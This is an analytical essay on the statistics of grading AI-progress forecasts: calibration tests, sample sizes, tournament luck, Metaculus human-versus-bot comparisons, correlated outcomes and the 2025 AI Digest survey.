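A calibrated forecaster will see between 13 and 19 events happen about 95% of the time, so a grader can't object to any result in that range. But the overconfident forecaster also gets a result in that range about 60% of the time. Even a result of exactly 16, which looks perfect, is only about three times as likely for the calibrated forecaster as for the overconfident one.

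To work out how many questions would be enough, a grader has to choose two error rates. By convention, the test should wrongly accuse a calibrated forecaster 5% of the time and catch a miscalibrated one 80% of the time (its "power"). If *c* is the claimed probability and *t* the true rate, the number of questions needed is approximately

*n* = [1.96√(*c*(1 − *c*)) + 0.84√(*t*(1 − *t*))]² / (*c* − *t*)².

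| Claimed probability | True rate | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 36 |
| 80% | 65% | 63 |
| 80% | 70% | 137 |
| 80% | 75% | 528 |

Detecting an error half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. The same figures apply to the coverage of 80% credible intervals. If a forecaster publishes ten such intervals a year and they contain the true value only 70% of the time, a grader would need almost 14 years of forecasts to reliably detect the shortfall.

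Forecasts of unlikely events are even harder to check, because nearly all the information comes from the few events that happen. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026), a statistical paper on forecasts of extremes, treats the number of misses as the sample size. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent events whose true chance is 3%, there is a 19% chance that at most one happens and the forecaster looks well calibrated. Many of the AI events that people most want to be warned about are unlikely.

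### Sorting forecasts into bands

The figure of 137 questions applies to one probability. Forecasters use the whole scale, and a reliability diagram with ten bands splits their questions among them. Someone who uses all the bands equally would need about 1,370 resolved questions to get 137 into the 80% band. The 38 resolved questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament would average fewer than four per band. With four questions in a band, the observed frequency can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so the dot for a calibrated forecaster's 80% forecasts can't lie on the diagonal.

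If a grader tests each of ten bands at the 5% level, a perfectly calibrated forecaster also has a 40% chance of failing at least one test. The usual remedy is to test each band at a stricter level, but at 0.5% the 80% band needs 228 questions instead of 137. Wider bands would hold more questions, though a forecaster who is too high at 65% and too low at 75% could then look calibrated, because the two errors cancel within the band.

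### Testing all the forecasts together

A grader who gives up on saying where the errors lie can use every question in a single test. The simplest one adds up the stated probabilities and compares the total with the number of events that happened:

*z* = (Σ*y* − Σ*p*) / √(Σ*p*(1 − *p*)).

A value above about 2 or below about -2 is evidence against calibration. If a forecaster uses probabilities from 5% to 95% equally often, and those probabilities are ten percentage points too low on average, this test needs about 130 questions in total, a tenth of what the banded approach requires. The test suits AI forecasts fairly well, since the usual complaint about them is that they are consistently too low or too high.

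Comparing the expected number of events with the actual number can't detect plain overconfidence. Ben, who said 95% for five events and 5% for another five, expected five events, and five happened. To detect his overconfidence, the grader can restate each forecast below 50% as a forecast that the event won't happen. Ben then has ten forecasts at 95%, of which eight came true. If those ten questions are his whole record, a calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 9% of the time, which is too often to conclude that Ben is overconfident. With 16 correct out of 20, the figure would be 1.6%. Severe overconfidence can therefore show up in a couple of dozen questions if the grader tests for it specifically.

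The standard pooled test for numerical forecasts uses the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome fell, known as the probability integral transform. If a forecaster is calibrated, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) extends the test to people who state only a few percentiles, as the Planned Obsolescence forecaster did by giving 15, 24 and 40 hours as the 20th, 50th and 80th. Over many such forecasts, 20% of outcomes should fall below the lowest figure, 30% in each of the two gaps between figures, and 20% above the highest.

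A histogram of the percentiles shows what kind of error a forecaster makes. If the outcomes pile up at one end, the forecasts are biased. If they pile up at both ends, the ranges are too narrow, and if they pile up in the middle, the ranges are too wide. The test result alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so statisticians usually publish the histogram with it.

### Comparing two forecasters

People often care less about whether a forecaster is calibrated than about whether one forecaster is better than another. For Metaculus, Nikos Bosse used a simulation with known "true" probabilities to study how many questions it takes to tell which of two forecasters is better.

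Bosse drew 1,000 true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1 and drew an outcome for each. A perfect forecaster reported the true probabilities, and four others reported them with random errors. Bosse added the errors to the log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because going from 94.5% to 99.5% is a much bigger change in confidence than going from 50% to 55%. The errors were normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1 depending on the forecaster. At the highest noise level, an error of one standard deviation turns 50% into 27% or 73%, and 90% into 77% or 96%.

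Bosse repeated the exercise 1,000 times, scored the forecasts with the log score, and used a paired t-test to compare each noisy forecaster with the perfect one over different numbers of questions. The test takes the difference between the two forecasters' scores on each question, averages the differences, and measures how large the average is relative to its standard error.

The perfect forecaster had a mean log score of 0.501 and the noisiest one 0.581. With 100 questions, which Bosse considers a lot for a typical tournament, the test still detected a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. Over 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one in about 8% of tournaments. The forecaster with half as much noise, whose probabilities were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points, beat the perfect one about 24% of the time. Real forecasters can't do better than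 the perfect one, so many real contests will be closer than these. Bosse assumed the questions were independent, and correlated questions would make the results less reliable.

A formula gives a similar answer. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, describe a benchmark that compares AI systems' Brier scores with those of prediction-market prices. If an event has a true probability *q*, the market says *b* and the AI system says *p*, the variance of the difference between their scores is

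4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)².

If events have a true chance of 50% and an AI system's forecasts differ from the market's by 15 percentage points, a one-sided 5% test with 80% power needs 56 questions to detect an average advantage of 0.05 in Brier score, 348 to detect 0.02 and 1,392 to detect 0.01. If the system always gives the true probability and the market is always 15 points off, the system's average advantage is 0.15², or 0.0225, and detecting it takes about 275 questions.

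### Why shared questions help

Those numbers would be much higher if the two forecasters had answered different questions. Most of the variation in a score comes from the questions, and when both forecasters answer the same ones, subtracting one score from the other removes most of that variation.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also ran a simulation of 350 predictions per forecaster, which shows the size of the effect. One simulated AI system had a mean Brier score of 0.1945 and the market 0.1995, each with a standard error of about 0.01. If they had answered separate sets of questions, the difference of 0.005 would have had a standard error of about 0.014. On shared questions the standard error was 0.0036. An unpaired comparison would have needed about 16 times as many questions to be as precise. (Even the paired comparison failed to show that this system was better than the market, although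 the simulation had given it better information.)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same point about ordinary tests of language models. Similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, but researchers benefit from this only if they compare the models question by question. When forecasters have answered different questions, ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment is an imperfect substitute for that comparison.

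### Why the winner is often not one of the best

*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) uses a simple model to demonstrate a further problem with tournaments that have hundreds of entrants. The model has 100 questions, ten at each of the true probabilities 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. On each question, a contestant with error *σ* forecasts *σ* too high or *σ* too low at random, and the contestant with the lowest total squared error wins.

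When two contestants compete, the more accurate one usually wins. A contestant whose error is 10 percentage points has a 78% chance of beating one whose error is 15 points, and a 92% chance of beating one whose error is 20. But when Aldous entered 300 contestants, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points, the most likely winner ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won.

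The best contestants make nearly the same forecasts and so get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants score worse on average, but their scores vary more, and with so many of them a few will have erred in the lucky direction on most questions. Aldous gives the example of 100 events that each have a true chance of 50%. A perfect forecaster scores exactly 25, whatever happens. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random expects a worse score of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so has roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. In a field of 300, Aldous expects a winning score of about 23.

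The result is less extreme when nobody is close to perfect. With errors from 15 to 45 points, the most accurate contestants are the most likely to win, but they win less often than most people would guess. The model also assumes that contestants err independently, but real contestants rely on much the same evidence and probably tend to err in the same direction. Superforecasters stayed accurate over hundreds of questions in the years after their selection, which is good evidence that some people have lasting skill, and much stronger evidence than a single win.

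AI forecasting contests have about as many entrants as Aldous's model, and the AI Digest survey for 2025 had even more. The Metaculus Cup, which people and AI systems enter together, has only about fifty questions a season, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) acknowledges that such contests involve "a heavy dose of luck". First place in either contest is weak evidence that the winner is the best forecaster, and weaker evidence that the winner is calibrated.

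### Professionals against bots

Metaculus has run one of the most careful comparisons of two groups of forecasters. In each season of its FutureEval tournament, teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots answer the same questions on politics, business, science, AI and many other subjects. In spring 2026, Metaculus drew the shared questions at random from the bots' larger set and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It also chose the bot team by its results on the other questions, so luck on the shared ones couldn't affect which bots were chosen.

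The head-to-head score is a Peer score with only two participants, and it is negative when the bots do worse than the professionals. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did (for example, 45% instead of 55%).

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
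| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The summer interval in the table is calculated from those two figures.

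About a hundred questions were enough to detect a large gap. In spring 2025 the bots lost to the professionals by 20 points over 93 questions, and Metaculus calculated a p-value of 0.00001. The change since then, from −20.03 to −1.25, is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the same number of questions can't show which team is now better. If the professionals are 1.25 points ahead, and scores vary as much as they did in spring 2026, confirming the lead at the usual error rates would take about 1,650 shared questions. That is 17 tournaments of the same size, and the bots would change long before all of them were finished.

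An apparent trend in such scores may not reflect a real change in performance. In the seasons before 2026, the bots' score rose slightly from −11.3 to −8.9, then fell steeply to −17.7 and −20.03. Metaculus noted that a constant true score of −15 would have been consistent with all four results.

### "No significant gap" and "equal"

The p-value of 0.935 means that if the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points 93.5% of the time. It is easy to misread as a 93.5% chance that the teams are equally good. A gap this small would also be common if one team were slightly better, so the test gives little reason to prefer "equal" to "slightly different".

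The confidence intervals are more informative. The summer result is closer to zero than the spring one, but its interval is nearly twice as wide. That interval includes a 6-point lead for either the professionals or the bots, so in that sense summer provided less evidence of equality than spring did.

To show that two forecasters are practically equal, a grader has to decide beforehand on a margin, the largest gap that would not matter, and then collect enough data for the whole interval to fit inside it. The spring result barely passes with a margin of 5 points and fails with a margin of 3. The summer result fails with either margin. Metaculus set no such margin and was right to say that its spring result "should not be confused with a tie".

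Other comparisons of people and AI have led to stronger claims on weaker evidence. A 2024 experiment with only 31 questions found that the combined forecasts of twelve language models were statistically indistinguishable from those of a crowd of 925 people. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) objects that so few questions limit the statistical power, and cites Bosse's 24% figure in support. With 31 questions, the experiment was likely to miss a difference unless it was large.

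The forecaster whose 80% events happen 65% of the time passes the 20-question test more often than not, so passing doesn't show that a forecaster is calibrated. Showing that someone's 80% forecasts are right to within 5 percentage points requires a 95% interval that extends no more than 5 points either side of the observed frequency. That takes about 246 questions, even if exactly 80% of the events happen. I doubt anyone has that many independent short-range forecasts about AI at a single probability.

 

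### Checking results as they arrive

The calculations so far assume that the grader fixes the number of questions in advance and checks the scores once. People who follow AI forecasts check the scores all year and often announce a verdict when they look striking. If a grader applies an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%.

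Good Judgment reports that in March 2026 four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecaster median on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, and some commentators declared that AI had caught up. By April, after more questions had resolved, three of the four had fallen below the median.

Testing only at the end can also miss errors. Arnold and colleagues imagine a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year. If the model's forecasts are too high in the first half of the year and too low in the second, the errors can cancel, and the final test may not detect them.

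Their solution is a test that stays valid however often anyone looks. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the forecaster at odds that the forecaster should consider fair. Suppose the forecaster keeps saying 80%, and the gambler suspects that the true rate is 70%. Each time the event happens, the gambler's money is multiplied by 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, and each time it doesn't, by 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. If 80% is right, the expected multiplier is

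0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1,

so the gambler gains nothing on average. The chance that the money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, and a grader can reject the forecaster's calibration at the 5% level as soon as it does. Statisticians call the gambler's money an e-value. If the true rate is 70%, reaching $20 takes a little over 100 questions on average, so the freedom to look at any time costs little in this example. The gambler must choose each bet before seeing the outcome, however, and a poor choice can make the test very slow.

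*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) applies the same idea to differences between two forecasters' scores. Older methods, such as Diebold and Mariano's 1995 test, require a fixed sample size. Choe and Ramdas instead calculate a "confidence sequence", a series of intervals that has a 95% chance of containing the true average difference at every point in time. They tried it on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing the website FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with Las Vegas betting odds. The odds were better, but the intervals consistently excluded a tie only from about the 10,000th game.

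They also list forecasts for the seven games of the 2019 World Series, including those of an imaginary Washington Nationals fan who gives the team at least a 60% chance in every game. The fan's Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.295 for the betting odds and 0.302 for FiveThirtyEight. A forecast of 50% for every game would have scored 0.25, better than all three.

Multiplying the gambler's winnings in this way requires each bet to remain fair given the earlier results, and AI forecasts seldom meet that condition. In a survey that collects every forecast in January, a surprising model release in March can change the odds on all the questions still open, and the forecasters can't revise their forecasts. A grader can instead average the e-values from separate questions, which is valid even when the outcomes are related, but the evidence then accumulates much more slowly.

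### Evidence of overconfidence before any outcome

One kind of miscalibration can be visible before any question resolves. In November 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini published a survey of about 30 questions on the state of AI in 2027 and 2030. Half of the questions asked for a probability, and the other half asked for a range that the respondent was 90% sure would contain the answer (Carlini, 2024, *You should forecast the future of AI*).

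Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, describes a question that asked what percentage of the other participants the best AI system would have beaten in a major programming contest. Respondents gave ranges they claimed to be 90% sure of, and any of them could have answered "0 to 100". Their ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no possible answer lay inside more than half of them, so at most half of the respondents could be right. Carlini reports that this overconfidence was consistent across all the questions.

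If three people give ranges of 10–20, 30–40 and 50–60, at most one range can contain the answer, so the group's coverage can't exceed a third. For each question, a grader can count how many ranges contain each possible answer and take the highest count. If that count is consistently well below 90% of respondents across questions, the group's 90% ranges are too narrow, whatever happens in 2027.

The method can't identify which respondents are overconfident, since some may be perfectly calibrated. It also can't show whether the group expects too much or too little of AI. And it detects overconfidence only when people disagree. If all the respondents had given the same narrow range, the highest count would have been 100%, even though they could all have been wrong.

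## Why forecasts about AI progress turn out right or wrong together

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that questions resolve independently, but questions about AI seldom do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* recounts that when Google released Gemini 3, it published a table in which the model had the best score on nineteen benchmarks. If a forecaster had had a question open on each benchmark, that one release would have made "yes" more likely on all nineteen.

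Shared causes don't change a forecaster's expected score, but they make the actual score depend much more on luck. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives each of ten AI milestones an 80% chance. In half of all years, the ten milestones all happen or all fail, depending on a single breakthrough. In the other half, they are independent. Each milestone still has an 80% chance of happening.

| Result for a calibrated forecaster | Ten independent events | Events decided together half the time |
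|---|---|---|
| All ten happen | 11% | 45% |
| Five or fewer happen | 3% | 12% |
| None happens | 1 in 10 million | 10% |

When the ten events share a cause, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see none of them happen one year in ten. If the events were independent, a grader could safely conclude from the same result that the forecaster was badly calibrated.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent outcomes that would carry as much information as a set of correlated ones. If each of *n* results has variance *σ*², and every pair has the same correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average is

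(*σ*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

The average of *m* independent results has variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent questions. Medical researchers use the same correction when they assign whole clinics, instead of individual patients, to a treatment. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* calls the denominator the design effect, the factor by which a trial has to grow because patients of the same clinic resemble each other.

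| Correlation | 10 questions | 100 questions | Unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The last column is 1/*ρ*, the upper limit on how many independent questions a set of correlated ones can be worth. At a correlation of 0.5, that limit is two, so a grader who adds ninety more questions of the same sort gains almost nothing.

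The *ρ* in the formula is the correlation between the results the grader averages, so it depends on the test. Suppose a calibrated forecaster's errors follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 between questions. If the test is whether outcomes land above the forecaster's medians, the results have a correlation of only a third, and ten questions give as much information as 2.5 independent ones. If the test is whether outcomes land inside the forecaster's 80% intervals, the correlation is about 0.16, and ten questions give as much information as about four. The correlation is lower for intervals because scoring each one as a hit or a miss discards the size and direction of the error, and with them much of what the questions have in common. Shared causes therefore weaken a test of whether someone expects too much or too little of AI more than a test of whether their ranges are wide enough.

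### How closely benchmark scores move together

Measuring the correlation between forecast errors directly would take many years of forecasts. The closest available evidence comes from Epoch AI, which looked at 15 benchmarks and found that AI models tend to rank in the same order on all of them. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. Adding a maths question to a set about coding therefore provides only slightly more new information than adding another coding question.

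Other datasets give similar results. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) studied 96 model configurations with scores on the same twelve benchmarks, using a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.79, and a single dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts that share at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Its data also came from Artificial Analysis, so the two results are not independent. In Epoch AI's larger but less complete collection, the main dimension accounted for about half of the variation.

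These figures probably all overstate the correlation between forecast errors. Forecasters already expect newer models to beat older ones, so their forecasts can be wrong together only when results differ from what they expected. Epoch AI warns that its correlations are inflated where a benchmark covers a long period. METR's time horizons, for instance, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test.

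Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting the part of each score that a model's release date predicts. This reduced the leading factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, the size of this change is very uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a drop of 33. Zhu also cites *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), in which adjusting for scale lowered the mean correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48.

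A correlation of around 0.5 between errors on benchmark questions is plausible, but it is a guess. Forecasters usually predict the best score that any model will reach by a date, and the best scores on different benchmarks can come from different companies. In 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro produced the final figure for one benchmark in the AI Digest survey, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 produced the figure for another. One company's disappointing model therefore does less to lower the best scores across all the benchmarks.

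Epoch AI considers two explanations for the pattern. In the "deep" explanation, one general ability governs how well a model does at everything. In the "contingent" one, developers work on many unrelated skills at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI's data contain a weaker second dimension on which Claude models do well at computer tasks and less well at maths and vision, which it takes as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Forecasts could fail together under either explanation, after a technical surprise if there is one general ability, or after a sudden change in developers' budgets if they pay for each skill separately. In the second case, a forecaster would need to watch investment as closely as research.

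### The 2025 AI Digest survey

The survey that supplied the three risk-rating forecasts scored earlier is a real example of these problems. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that it was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and that every question was optional. After the organisers filtered the data, 421 participants remained. Most had heard of the survey through AI Digest's posts on X, its mailing list and the organisers' own networks, and some well-known AI researchers shared their answers with their followers.

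The respondents were far from representative of the public or of AI researchers. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

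Besides the probabilities for OpenAI's risk ratings, the organisers asked for seven numbers, all for the end of 2025. Five were the best scores on benchmarks related to AI research. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real projects, and Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld has several hundred everyday computer tasks, and FrontierMath has several hundred very hard maths problems. The other two numbers were the revenue figure from the question scored earlier and the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

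| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Some of these outcomes are open to dispute. The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, those for SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld were fairly close, and the one for Cybench was 20 percentage points too low. Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, while public concern rose much less than respondents expected.

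The errors didn't all go in the same direction, which is some evidence that the seven outcomes didn't all depend on the same thing. The SWE-bench Verified score fell short of the median forecast in the same year that the Cybench score far exceeded its own, even though both benchmarks involve a lot of coding. But several forecasts can also be wrong together because forecasters relied on the same mistaken belief. Based on explanations from a few dozen respondents, Epoch AI suspects that many expected companies to withhold high Cybench scores because these would draw attention to dangerous abilities. It thinks the same belief may partly explain why respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for weapons risks.

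The organisers gave all the respondents the same outdated starting total for revenue. It was $4.7 billion and used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, while Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents doubled or tripled the starting total. Tripling $4.7 billion gives $14.1 billion, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated total explains part of the error, but most of it came from revenue growing about 4.8 times in a year. Ajeya Cotra, the Planned Obsolescence forecaster, finished third in the whole survey and still predicted only $17 billion, apparently by multiplying the same starting total.

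The organisers also compared forecasters by when they expected human-level AI. On the benchmark questions, those who expected it by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, and those who expected it later had a mean of +0.059. Individual scores on the leaderboard ran from around −6 to 2, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (t-test, p = 0.39).

That test compares hundreds of people, but they all answered the same five benchmark questions in the same year. Respondents with short timelines tended to forecast higher scores. If a strong model had arrived in December and lifted several benchmarks well above the medians, that group would probably have won by a clear margin, while a disappointing autumn would have favoured the other group. The p-value doesn't account for either possibility, so the test shows that neither group did noticeably better given how 2025 went,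 but not which group understands AI progress better.

Correlated outcomes can also put worse forecasters at the top of a ranking. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that an honest forecaster averages over the ways a key event might go, whereas someone trying to rank first does better by betting on one of them. For example, ten AI questions might each have an 80% chance of "yes" in a fast year and 20% in a slow one, with both kinds of year equally likely. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who says 80% on every question expects 0.16 in a fast year and 0.52 in a slow one, for an average of 0.34, which is much worse. Yet the gambler beats the honest forecaster in about 44% of years, so a contest held in only one year can't show which of them forecasts better.

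### Seven outcomes behind 906 intervals

Respondents could add an 80% credible interval to each of their seven numbers. Epoch AI published the percentage of these intervals that contained the outcome. The counts in the third column are calculated from those percentages.

| Question | Valid intervals | Contained the outcome | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 127 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 129 | 86.6% |
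| OSWorld | 127 | 109 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 101 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 111 | 81 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 91 | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 111 | 64 | 57.7% |
| All seven | 906 | 702 | 77.5% |

Pooled coverage of 77.5% looks like very good calibration for 80% intervals. If the 906 intervals were independent, the margin of error would be only about 2.7 percentage points, and the respondents' long-run coverage would lie between about 75% and 80%.

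But the 906 intervals were forecasts of only seven numbers. A single result, revenue of $30.4 billion, determined whether 111 of them were correct. Treating each question's coverage as a single observation gives a mean of 76.7% and a 95% interval from about 67% to 87%. Respondents whose intervals were moderately too narrow, or moderately too wide, could easily have produced these results.

The differences between the seven rows imply that hits on the same question have a correlation of about 0.06. There are about 129 intervals per question, and by the effective sample size formula, even this small correlation makes them equivalent to about 15 independent ones. All 906 are equivalent to about 104. Even that number is too high, because it accounts for what respondents had in common on each question but not for anything in 2025 that affected several questions together. Data from a single year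 can't show how large such an effect is.

Pooled coverage could have been very different in another year. If one unexpectedly strong model had raised scores on SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and OSWorld so far that their coverage fell to the level of the revenue question, pooled coverage would have been 64%, and the same forecasts would have looked badly overconfident. If instead revenue had grown at the pace most forecasters expected and 87% of intervals had contained it, pooled coverage would have been 81%.

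Adding respondents would not have helped much. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that sources with correlated errors provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent sources, and that the upper limits on this number "tend to be remarkably low". The respondents read the same background notes, and many followed the same researchers. Binksmith and colleagues also found that most answers to different questions were positively correlated, so a person who expected high scores in maths tended to expect rapid change elsewhere too. One person's seven intervals therefore partly reflect a single opinion about the speed of AI progress.

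Of the 906 pooled intervals, 77.5% contained the outcome. That is a respectable result for AI enthusiasts, whom one might have expected to be very overconfident, and it shows that their ranges were not far too narrow for the year they were forecasting.

This doesn't show that any particular respondent was calibrated. If half of the intervals came from cautious people whose ranges contain the outcome 95% of the time, and half from overconfident people whose ranges contain it 60% of the time, the pooled coverage would also be 77.5%. No respondent gave more than seven intervals, which is far too few to tell which group they belonged to. If outcomes were independent, a calibrated person would miss three or more out of seven about 15% of the time. Intervals were also optional, and only 37% of answers included a valid one. People who state a range may be more careful than those who don't.

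The rows of the table are more useful than the pooled figure of 77.5%. Coverage was above 80% on three benchmarks and well below 80% on revenue, and these errors offset each other in the pooled figure. The median revenue forecast was about half the outcome, so most of the revenue intervals that missed were presumably too low. Someone using these forecasts to plan data centres would have needed to know that.

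### How o3 moved the whole group

About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 24% on FrontierMath, a benchmark less than two months old on which the previous best was 2%. Only people who had not yet answered the survey could take the news into account. The leaderboard includes 138 people who forecast before the announcement and 275 who forecast after it.

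The earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025 was out of date before that year began. Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's score of 24% already exceeded it. Epoch AI says this median was "around 30%" below the eventual result of 40.7%, and that the median after o3 was around 10% too high. These must be percentage points, because a forecast 30% lower in relative terms would have been about 28%, which o3 had not exceeded. The two medians were therefore roughly 11% and 51%, so the o3 announcement raised the group's typical forecast by about 40 points.

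The combined median of 40% thus comes from two groups that were both wrong. It landed close to the outcome of 40.7% partly because of how many people happened to answer before or after the announcement. If the organisers had closed the survey in mid-December, its FrontierMath forecast would have been far off.

Later respondents understandably forecast too high, because they had seen the score rise twelvefold in a single step and had no other data on how the benchmark behaved. Epoch AI's analysis acknowledges the same mistake in its own expectations, which in May 2025 were that the score would clearly pass 50% by December and that 75% was a reasonable forecast. The reported score of 24% was also somewhat high, since it was OpenAI's own figure and Epoch AI's tests of o3 found at most 18.7%. Hundreds of people adjusted their views to that one number, so any error in it affected all of their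 forecasts.

Binksmith and colleagues say that people who answered after the o3 announcement were generally more optimistic about RE-Bench too, although o3's most striking result was in maths. This is sensible if scores on different benchmarks share a cause, but it also made the errors on those questions more closely related.

A forecaster's rank also depended on whether they answered before or after o3. AI Futures Project reports that its staff member Daniel Kokotajlo ranked 41st of 413 on the leaderboard, but eighth among the 138 who answered before o3. So 33 of the 40 people ahead of him answered after it. Later respondents were more than twice as likely as earlier ones to be in the top 40, and some of the difference between the two groups' scores is due to when they answered.

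### What graders can do about it

The most direct remedy is to group related questions and treat each group as one observation. In the AI Digest survey, a grader might put the five benchmarks together and keep revenue and public concern separate. Coverage was 81.4% for the benchmarks, 57.7% for revenue and 73% for public concern. With three observations this far apart, the 95% interval for average coverage runs from about 41% to 100%, which rules out very little. Grouping helps a grader avoid claiming too much, but a firmer conclusion would need data that the survey didn't collect.

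Grouping questions also requires judgement. OpenAI's ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy depend heavily on coding and computer use, so a grader could reasonably group them with the benchmarks or with the other risk ratings, and reach different conclusions. Graders can at least choose the groups before they see the outcomes and publish a result for each group. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* recommends reporting scores by group instead of as a single total.

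Another approach is to ask about less related subjects. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write and resolve 1,499 questions about late 2025. They aimed for variety because related questions reduce statistical power. An AI model that compared random pairs of questions on the same topic rated 70% completely different and 2% quite similar. These ratings measure how similar the questions are, but the answers to quite different questions can still depend on the same event. The set included 121 questions on diplomacy over the Gaza war, and a single ceasefire agreement could have decided many of them.

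Variety also changes what the test measures. None of the twelve topics in that set was AI. A forecaster who does well on hurricanes, court cases and space launches has shown good general judgement, but may still underestimate the next AI model. Questions about AI that don't depend directly on model scores, such as those about court rulings, new laws and public opinion, are a reasonable compromise. For example, the public concern question in the AI Digest survey was one of only two on which the outcome was below the median forecast, and it revealed an error that more benchmark questions would not have revealed.

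Forecasters can make the shared cause explicit by deriving many benchmark forecasts from one forecast of overall progress. Cotra predicted that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one number, would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026. An index of 169 implied a score of about 85% on the main part of FrontierMath. Planned Obsolescence lowered that to perhaps 80% because progress slows as a benchmark nears its maximum. For other benchmarks in the index that were far from their maximum, the forecast was the score that 169 implied. If the index forecast is wrong, dozens of benchmark forecasts will also be wrong.

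Such forecasts are unusually easy to grade fairly. A grader can count the index as one outcome, then check whether each benchmark differed from what the actual index value implied. The remaining errors should be much closer to independent, but they would also be less interesting, because the index captures most of what people want to know. When Zhu used the average of the other benchmarks to predict scores on tests of paid professional work and similar tasks, that average explained 77% of the variation between models.

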